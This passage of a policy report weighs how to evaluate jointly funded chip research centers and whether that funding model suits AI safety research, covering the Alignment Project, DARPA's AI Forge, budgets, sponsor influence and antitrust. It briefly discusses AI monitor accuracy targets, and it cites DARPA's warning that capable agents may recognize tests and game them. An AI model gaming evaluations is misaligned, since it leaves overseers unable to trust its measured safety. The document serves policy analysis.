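The National Academies, GAO, the Defense Department and academic economists do not appear to have published any evaluation that measures how much the shared centers changed what companies sold. Several studies address related questions. The National Academies' *Description of Focus Center Research Program Centers* covers what each FCRP center worked on but not what came of it. Peña and colleagues examined how JUMP operated and what its participants thought of it. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies traced earlier DARPA research on spin and silicon radio circuits into commercial use worldwide, but it did so to support DARPA and chose technologies that had already succeeded.

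The sponsors' own accounts do not show which results reached products. On its page about STARnet, SRC promised the Pentagon a "significant payoff" without giving an example. *STARnet Established*, an entry in DARPA's timeline of its own innovations, describes the program's purpose and budget but names no product.

Part of the problem is a general lack of data. According to STAR METRICS, a federal project to measure the results of research spending, no existing data system systematically linked science funding to outcomes. But the National Science Foundation has published more about its own university centers. Its *Innovations* (2010) catalogs commercial products, processes and startups from its Engineering Research Centers. The ERC Association's *Impacts on Engineering Research and Technology* lists a portable defibrillator, an artificial retina and tornado radars among those centers' achievements.

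The National Science Foundation estimated that research at another group of centers had led member companies to spend about $75 million on research and development in fiscal 2003. This spending is better evidence than the companies' praise that the research was useful, although they might have spent some of the money anyway. SRC could ask its own members how much they have spent because of its centers' research.

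SEMATECH, the manufacturing consortium, has had more scrutiny. Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, wrote a doctoral dissertation on DARPA's relationship with it. But Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found only three earlier studies of its effects "with any claim to rigor":

- Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan estimated the return to member companies on a sample of projects. The companies had never consistently tracked their benefits, so the researchers had to count many of them as zero.
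- Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared research spending by members and other chip companies from 1971 to 1993. Membership seemed to reduce spending slightly.
- John Horrigan looked at share prices after SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that both made chips and used them in their own computers gained the most, and some outsiders seemed to gain as well.

Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH's members spent less on research, and concluded that the consortium mainly saved them from doing the same research twice. Flamm and Wang objected that the drop in spending does not prove this. In economic models, companies that plan their research together may spend less even when they cooperate to share the cost of research that benefits everyone. Because lower spending could mean either less waste or less research, an evaluator has to decide beforehand what would count as success.

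### How to test the shared centers

Comparing members with other companies would not work for the shared centers, because the programs are too small. Even if JUMP had led Intel to spend ten times the average member company's fee on additional research, Intel's R&D spending would have risen by only about 0.17 percent, too little for any statistical test to distinguish from ordinary changes in its budget.

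A much better comparison would be between professors whose teams narrowly won funding and professors whose teams narrowly lost. Both groups proposed work on themes the sponsors wanted, and the reviewers thought both were good. Suppose company patents cited 9 percent of the winners' papers before the competition and 12 percent afterward, and 7 percent of the losers' papers before and 8 percent afterward. The winners' share rose by 3 percentage points and the losers' by 1, so the estimated effect of the funding would be 2 points.

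The test is still valid if losing professors find money elsewhere, as they often would, because sponsors want to know what the centers add to the research that would have happened without them. A bigger problem is that the winners' papers might get more citations just because company engineers attend the centers' reviews. So the evaluator should also ask sponsors which results they used in development, and have engineers who don't know who funded the work judge its importance.

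The companies may be reluctant to answer, since saying what they use from the centers could reveal their plans to rivals that also pay for the program. An outside evaluator could keep the answers confidential and publish only totals. The evaluator would also have to track projects that failed, and check the same projects again after 10 and 15 years, long enough for a device like the FinFET to reach a factory.

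SRC already collects most of what such a study would need at the start, including proposals and reviewers' judgments. If SRC holds a competition in 2027 for a successor to JUMP 2.0, it could begin by keeping the records of the teams that lose.

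## What the model offers to AI safety funding

### Funds that already mix public and private money

Governments and companies have begun to jointly fund AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems doing what people intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners later raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about 21 percent of the total. Other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business, and several charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

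The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those teams improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty teams received funding, averaging £450,000 each. Their work is too recent to judge, but an evaluator could later compare them with the 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded.

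The fund is less of a single pool than its total suggests. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that Canada's own safety research program was paying for two Amii researchers' projects. The fund's future is also uncertain. UK AISI had promised another round for the summer of 2026, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely that year. It still expects to offer other academic grants. SRC's sponsors, by contrast, have followed each program with another since 1998, so professors could reasonably expect a new one to apply to when their center closed.

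In the United States, the National Science Foundation worked with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals on the safety of machine learning, with deadlines in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. NSF announced awards of $10.9 million, which went to 11 projects, according to Cooper (2024). NSF has since archived the call. (The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* has more than $10 million from AI developers and philanthropists, but no government money.)

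### DARPA's own version for AI

The closest counterpart to JUMP comes from DARPA itself. With NSF, it has set up AI Forge, which pays universities to work on three subjects:

- interpretability, which means finding out why an AI model behaves as it does
- control, which means keeping a model within the limits its operators set
- adversarial robustness, which means making a model resist people who try to attack or trick it

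DARPA's *AI Forge* has the same justification as the chip programs, that the research is "pre-competitive". Much of its organization is also similar to theirs. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), by DARPA's program manager Matthew Marge, shows a Governing Council, a Scientific Advisory Board of AI companies, and company liaisons. Riverside Research, a non-profit, does the administrative work that SRC does for JUMP 2.0.

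The terms of the awards, however, are very different:

| | JUMP 2.0 | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets an award | A center with about 20 professors | A project team led by one university |
| Length | Five years | 12 months |
| Maximum award | $5 million to $7 million a year | $1.5 million in the first cycle, plus computing |
| Calls for proposals | One for the whole program | About every six months |
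| What companies provide | Cash and liaisons | Model credits, computing and liaisons |
| Who makes the final choice | A council that includes the companies | A council led by DARPA and NSF |
| Who may use the results | Sponsors get a free license | Anyone, under an open-source license |

Marge's diagram has the government providing the "base funding", and the companies seem to contribute credits for using their models rather than cash. AI Forge therefore tests whether rival developers will cooperate on research, but not whether they will jointly pay for it.

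AI Forge is also much smaller than JUMP 2.0. DARPA anticipated "several" awards a year in *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities. Ten awards at the first cycle's maximum of $1.5 million would cost $15 million, less than a third of JUMP 2.0's annual budget. In late August 2026, AI Forge's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so the program has no results yet.

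### The objection to company money

NSF had already faced the main objection to such partnerships, which is that a company helps pay for research into the kinds of faults critics have found in its own products. In 2019, NSF and Amazon each promised $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI, including whether software that screens job applicants treats different groups alike. Two months before the announcement, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that Amazon's face analysis software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong about 31 percent of the time. Amazon disputed their method.

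Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, attacked the arrangement in *Nature* that May. He argued that companies were using their money to shape the science and ethics of AI, and that NSF had made public research a weaker counterweight to them by joining with Amazon. The influence also cost Amazon little, since its $10 million was about 0.03 percent of the $29 billion it had spent on technology and content in 2018.

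The program's rules partly addressed this. NSF chose the winners through its normal peer review, and Amazon had no say. Such a rule stops a company from rejecting a proposal it dislikes, but the company can still help choose the subject or refuse to renew its support. Professors who hope for more of the company's money may also avoid certain questions without being told to.

The Alignment Project has a similar rule. OpenAI said that its money would increase the number of projects but not affect which ones won, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. One winner was LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is designing an AI system that checks hypotheses and has as little ability as possible to pursue goals of its own. The leading developers sell AI agents that pursue goals, so the fund is open to approaches that compete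 with those of its sponsors. A harder test of the rule would be a proposal to show that a sponsor's product is unsafe.

AI Forge gives companies more influence. DARPA told universities in its request that representatives of AI companies might review their submissions. Marge's diagram also seems to show the companies helping to select projects, although the Governing Council decides. A professor who had found a way around one company's safeguards might have to explain the idea to that company before getting money to test it.

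Leaving the choice to government does not guarantee independence either. NSF and DARPA developed AI Forge with a Commerce Department center that sets AI standards and is supposed to be independent. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. DARPA also has its own interests, since it wants AI that the armed forces can use.

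### A budget the size of JUMP 2.0's

JUMP 2.0's budget of $245 million over five years averages $49 million a year, or $7 million for each of its seven centers. If an AI safety program had the same budget, with developers paying 60 percent and the government 40 percent, developers would pay $29.4 million a year and the government $19.6 million. Six developers splitting their share equally would each pay $4.9 million a year.

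Six is a realistic number. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House already has an accord with six frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models.

They could easily afford it. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day, so the company would earn its annual contribution in 38 minutes. OpenAI's single payment to the Alignment Project, about $7.5 million, was more than one year's share.

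Companies have made much larger contributions in kind. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had pledged resources to a federal research consortium. The $2.4 billion total is almost ten times JUMP 2.0's five-year budget. The pledges show that rival developers will support shared research when a government asks. But credits are worth less than cash to a research program, because they can't pay a doctoral student and a researcher can usually spend them only on the donor's models. If a company spends 50 cents on the computing behind each dollar of credit, a $4.9 million contribution costs it only $2.45 million.

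The sums are small enough that the government could pay the developers' share too. This would cost it an extra $29.4 million a year and avoid most of Benkler's objection. But the chip programs suggest that paying a fee makes a company somewhat more committed to the research. Peña and colleagues found that companies value research less when they have no part in choosing it, and a safety method protects people only once a developer uses it. Developers also control access to their models, and public money can't replace that access.

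### A roadmap for safety

The chip companies could plan research together because they had agreed on what they would need and when. AI developers have started to do something similar. In January 2026, eight of them met with more than 15 chief AI officers from defense and intelligence agencies at a workshop that helped produce an agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). It lists five challenges for each of three subjects.

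It is encouraging that eight rivals could agree on a list of unsolved problems, but the list is much less precise than the chip roadmap. It contains open questions, such as how to build secure "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do.

A roadmap could set a more exact target, such as a program that monitors an AI agent and catches 99 percent of its harmful actions while wrongly flagging only 0.01 percent of its harmless ones. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, that would mean about one false alarm a day. If the monitor flagged 1 percent of harmless actions instead, people would have to look into about 100 false alarms a day for each agent. The roadmap could mark this entry red until somebody has a credible way to build such a monitor.

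The roadmap could also set a target for speed. If an agent has to wait two seconds for approval of each action, it will spend more than five and a half hours waiting over 10,000 actions. DARPA suggests making the agent wait only when the stakes are high. If that applies to 2 percent of its actions, the delay falls to less than seven minutes. But the monitor must then judge correctly which actions are risky, so the roadmap would also need a target for the accuracy of those judgments.

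Such numbers are less reliable in AI than in chip manufacturing. Measuring an insulating layer on a chip doesn't change its thickness, but DARPA warns in its agenda that capable agents may learn to recognize a test and game it. A monitor could meet its target in the laboratory and fail in use. Any safety forecast would need to specify how researchers check that the test still works, and be revised often.

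### Five-year centers and new models every few months

JUMP 2.0 asked for research that would become useful in 8 to 12 years. During a five-year award, a chip company might introduce two new generations of manufacturing technology. If an AI developer releases a new model every four months, it would release 15 in that time, and methods that researchers develop for the first may not work on the last.

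AI Forge's agenda shows how quickly priorities change. The June 2026 version had three subjects and 15 challenges. By November, AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed four subjects and nine challenges. The new subject, assurance, covers how people can justify their trust in a system, and the problem of checking scientific results that are beyond human experts moved there. The control subject gained a challenge about AI systems that carry out research by themselves.

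All three original subjects survived, however, which suggests that a theme can last much longer than a task. Some of the Alignment Project's research also depends little on any particular model. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions current optimizers will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimizer whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, researchers could predict how often training will produce a given kind of solution and perhaps steer it away from dangerous ones. Another team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is applying the theory of incentives and information to the rules people set for AI systems. Both subjects will probably still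 matter in five years.

Very short awards also have drawbacks. A 12-month project does not guarantee doctoral students enough funding to finish their degrees, and it steers teams toward questions they can answer within a year. But SRC's year-long selection process would be too slow for urgent work. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract within 30 days of selection.

A program could combine the two by committing to a theme and its students for five years and choosing some of the individual projects every six or twelve months. A center could spend half of its $7 million a year on long-term work and still have enough left for two projects at AI Forge's $1.5 million limit.

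### Working on models that outsiders cannot see

A chip professor can build and measure a new transistor in a university clean room. AI safety researchers often need access to a leading developer's newest model, preferably before its public release, and they could never afford to build such a model themselves.

How much access to a model researchers need depends on their question. Suppose a team suspects that one internal signal makes a model refuse dangerous requests. To test this, the researchers switch off the signal while the model is running and see whether the refusals stop. This requires changing the numbers inside the model, but ordinary model credits only let them send requests and read the answers.

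AI Forge offers cloud access in its first cycle and does not support models that a university runs on its own machines. One challenge on its June agenda was to find the internal causes of a model's behavior, and another was to trace failures without seeing inside the model. The second is a much better fit for the access developers are likely to offer.

Researchers can also download open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public. Marge's slides describe Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as coming close to American models. Such models are good for developing methods, and other researchers can repeat the work. But the work may miss behavior that appears only in more capable models or results from one developer's training methods.

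Developers have good reasons to guard unreleased models, since a leak could reveal trade secrets or help criminals. Liaisons could give researchers some access without the models leaving the company. A professor could develop a test on an open-weight model and send the code to a liaison, who would run it on the unreleased model and send back the results. But the professor would have to trust the company to run the test properly and report a bad result, so an outside auditor should be able to repeat a sample of the tests.

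### Antitrust law and open results

Competitors that make agreements with one another can break antitrust law. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduces this risk for joint research. Under the act, courts weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Companies that notify the government of their venture also face smaller penalties. If a rival proves $10 million of harm, they owe $10 million plus costs instead of the usual $30 million.

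A shared program to invent better safety tests should fit comfortably within this law. An agreement among six developers not to release a model until it passes those tests would be much riskier, because it would limit what customers can buy. Daws reported that the government may let industry leaders set up an organization to regulate themselves on safety and security. Such an organization would go well beyond joint research. It would be wise to keep it separate from the research program, because a legal challenge to its standards could otherwise stop the research too.

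Publication is harder to settle. AI Forge wants researchers to release their work under permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. This is a great advantage for safety research, because developers who did not help pay for the program can also use the results, and their systems could harm people too. The chip programs gave sponsors a free license, but a company that refused to pay did not harm others by going without a better transistor.

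Open licenses also remove one reason to pay, because developers outside AI Forge get the same software as those inside it. Marge's slides list other benefits, including early releases, access to talented researchers, and help with clearances for secure facilities. These may be enough to persuade a company to contribute model credits, but they might not persuade every developer to pay $4.9 million a year. The sum is so small, though, that good relations with the government could be reason enough to pay it.

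Some results are dangerous to publish immediately. For example, a paper that explains how to get past a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes the problem. Software companies and security researchers commonly handle this by waiting a fixed time, often 90 days, before publishing. The fixed limit matters because a company that could delay publication indefinitely could bury the result.

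AI Forge also allows only US citizens and permanent residents to lead or co-lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part. The Pentagon has security reasons for this, but the rule excludes many people in a field that recruits worldwide. The Alignment Project accepts applicants from any country that can meet its terms, and its first winners came from eight countries.

### What developers gain from safety

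Every chip company can sell a better product if transistors improve, but AI developers' interest in safety is more mixed. Customers will pay for an agent that follows instructions and does not delete their files, so developers already spend their own money on reliability. DARPA says in its agenda that its challenges are underfunded because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". DARPA was arguing for its own program, but the companies at its workshop had helped to choose those challenges.

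For example, suppose a safety project costs $10 million and is worth $1 million to each of six developers. They would not fund it even as a group, because together they would gain only $6 million. If the project is also worth $20 million to everyone else because it prevents accidents, it is worth doing, but the government would have to pay at least $4 million, or 40 percent, to make it worthwhile for the companies. If each developer gained only $500,000, the government would have to pay at least 70 percent. The government share that worked for chips could therefore be too low for research whose benefits go mainly to the public.

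Some projects can harm a sponsor. A study that finds a serious flaw in one company's model may delay a launch or drive away customers. The company's rivals might welcome the study, but if the sponsors have to agree on every project, they will probably leave it out. Judging by their titles, none of the nine challenges on AI Forge's second agenda is about checking developers' claims about their own models.

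Regulation could change these incentives quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would also create a regulator that could block dangerous models. A developer that needs approval from an auditor or regulator has a direct use for a quick, trustworthy safety test.

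If a new model added 10 percent to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, each day of delay would cost the company about $18 million, so a shared test that shortened one review by a day would be worth more than three years of contributions. But developers would have less reason to pay for tests that make reviews stricter. The bills may also fail or change, and the task force can change its deadlines more easily than Congress can change a law.

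### What to copy and what to change

Pooling sponsors' money is worth copying because no single company then pays for any one project. When each sponsor pays for its own projects, a professor knows which company the results might offend. The pool should consist of cash, with model credits in addition, because otherwise a developer could meet its whole obligation by giving away spare computing.

Liaisons would be even more useful in AI safety than in chip research, since they could run tests on models that professors cannot access. JUMP 2.0 had 251 liaisons in its first year, which would be about 42 for each of six developers. If each liaison spent an hour a week on the program, a developer would give up roughly the time of one full-time employee.

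SRC's midpoint checkpoint lets sponsors redirect money without a new competition. An AI program would need checkpoints more often, because seven or eight models would be released by the midpoint of a five-year program. An annual checkpoint at which sponsors could move 20 percent of the year's budget would free $9.8 million for new problems while protecting most students' funding. Sponsors should not be able to use it to end a project because they dislike its findings.

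The quotas for new and early-career researchers would also suit a field that needs people from other disciplines. The Alignment Project attracted mathematicians and economists through an open competition, which suggests that a quota may not be necessary everywhere. AI Forge accepts only one proposal from each university per cycle. This keeps a few famous departments from dominating, but a university with two excellent ideas can submit only one of them.

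The biggest change would be to limit the sponsors' role in selecting research. Sponsors can reasonably help select research on methods they might use, such as better monitors, but they should have no part in selecting research that tests their own products or public claims. A program with $49 million a year could set aside a fifth of it for such tests and have an outside panel, whose members have no financial ties to the developers, select the projects. That would pay for six projects at AI Forge's limit, with some money left for repeating important experiments.

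Companies might see little value in this part of the program, as some did in the nCORE projects that NSF selected. This matters less for research that checks the sponsors, because auditors, regulators and customers can use the results even if the developers prefer not to.

Developers could still punish an unwelcome result by leaving. If one of the six withdrew its $4.9 million, the program would lose a tenth of its budget, which the government or the other companies could replace. If it also cut off access to its models, some projects would have to stop because nobody else could provide that access. Before the panel chooses any projects, each developer should therefore commit its money and model access for the full five years. The government should make the same commitment, since SRC's experience with SMART USA showed that a public sponsor can leave early too.
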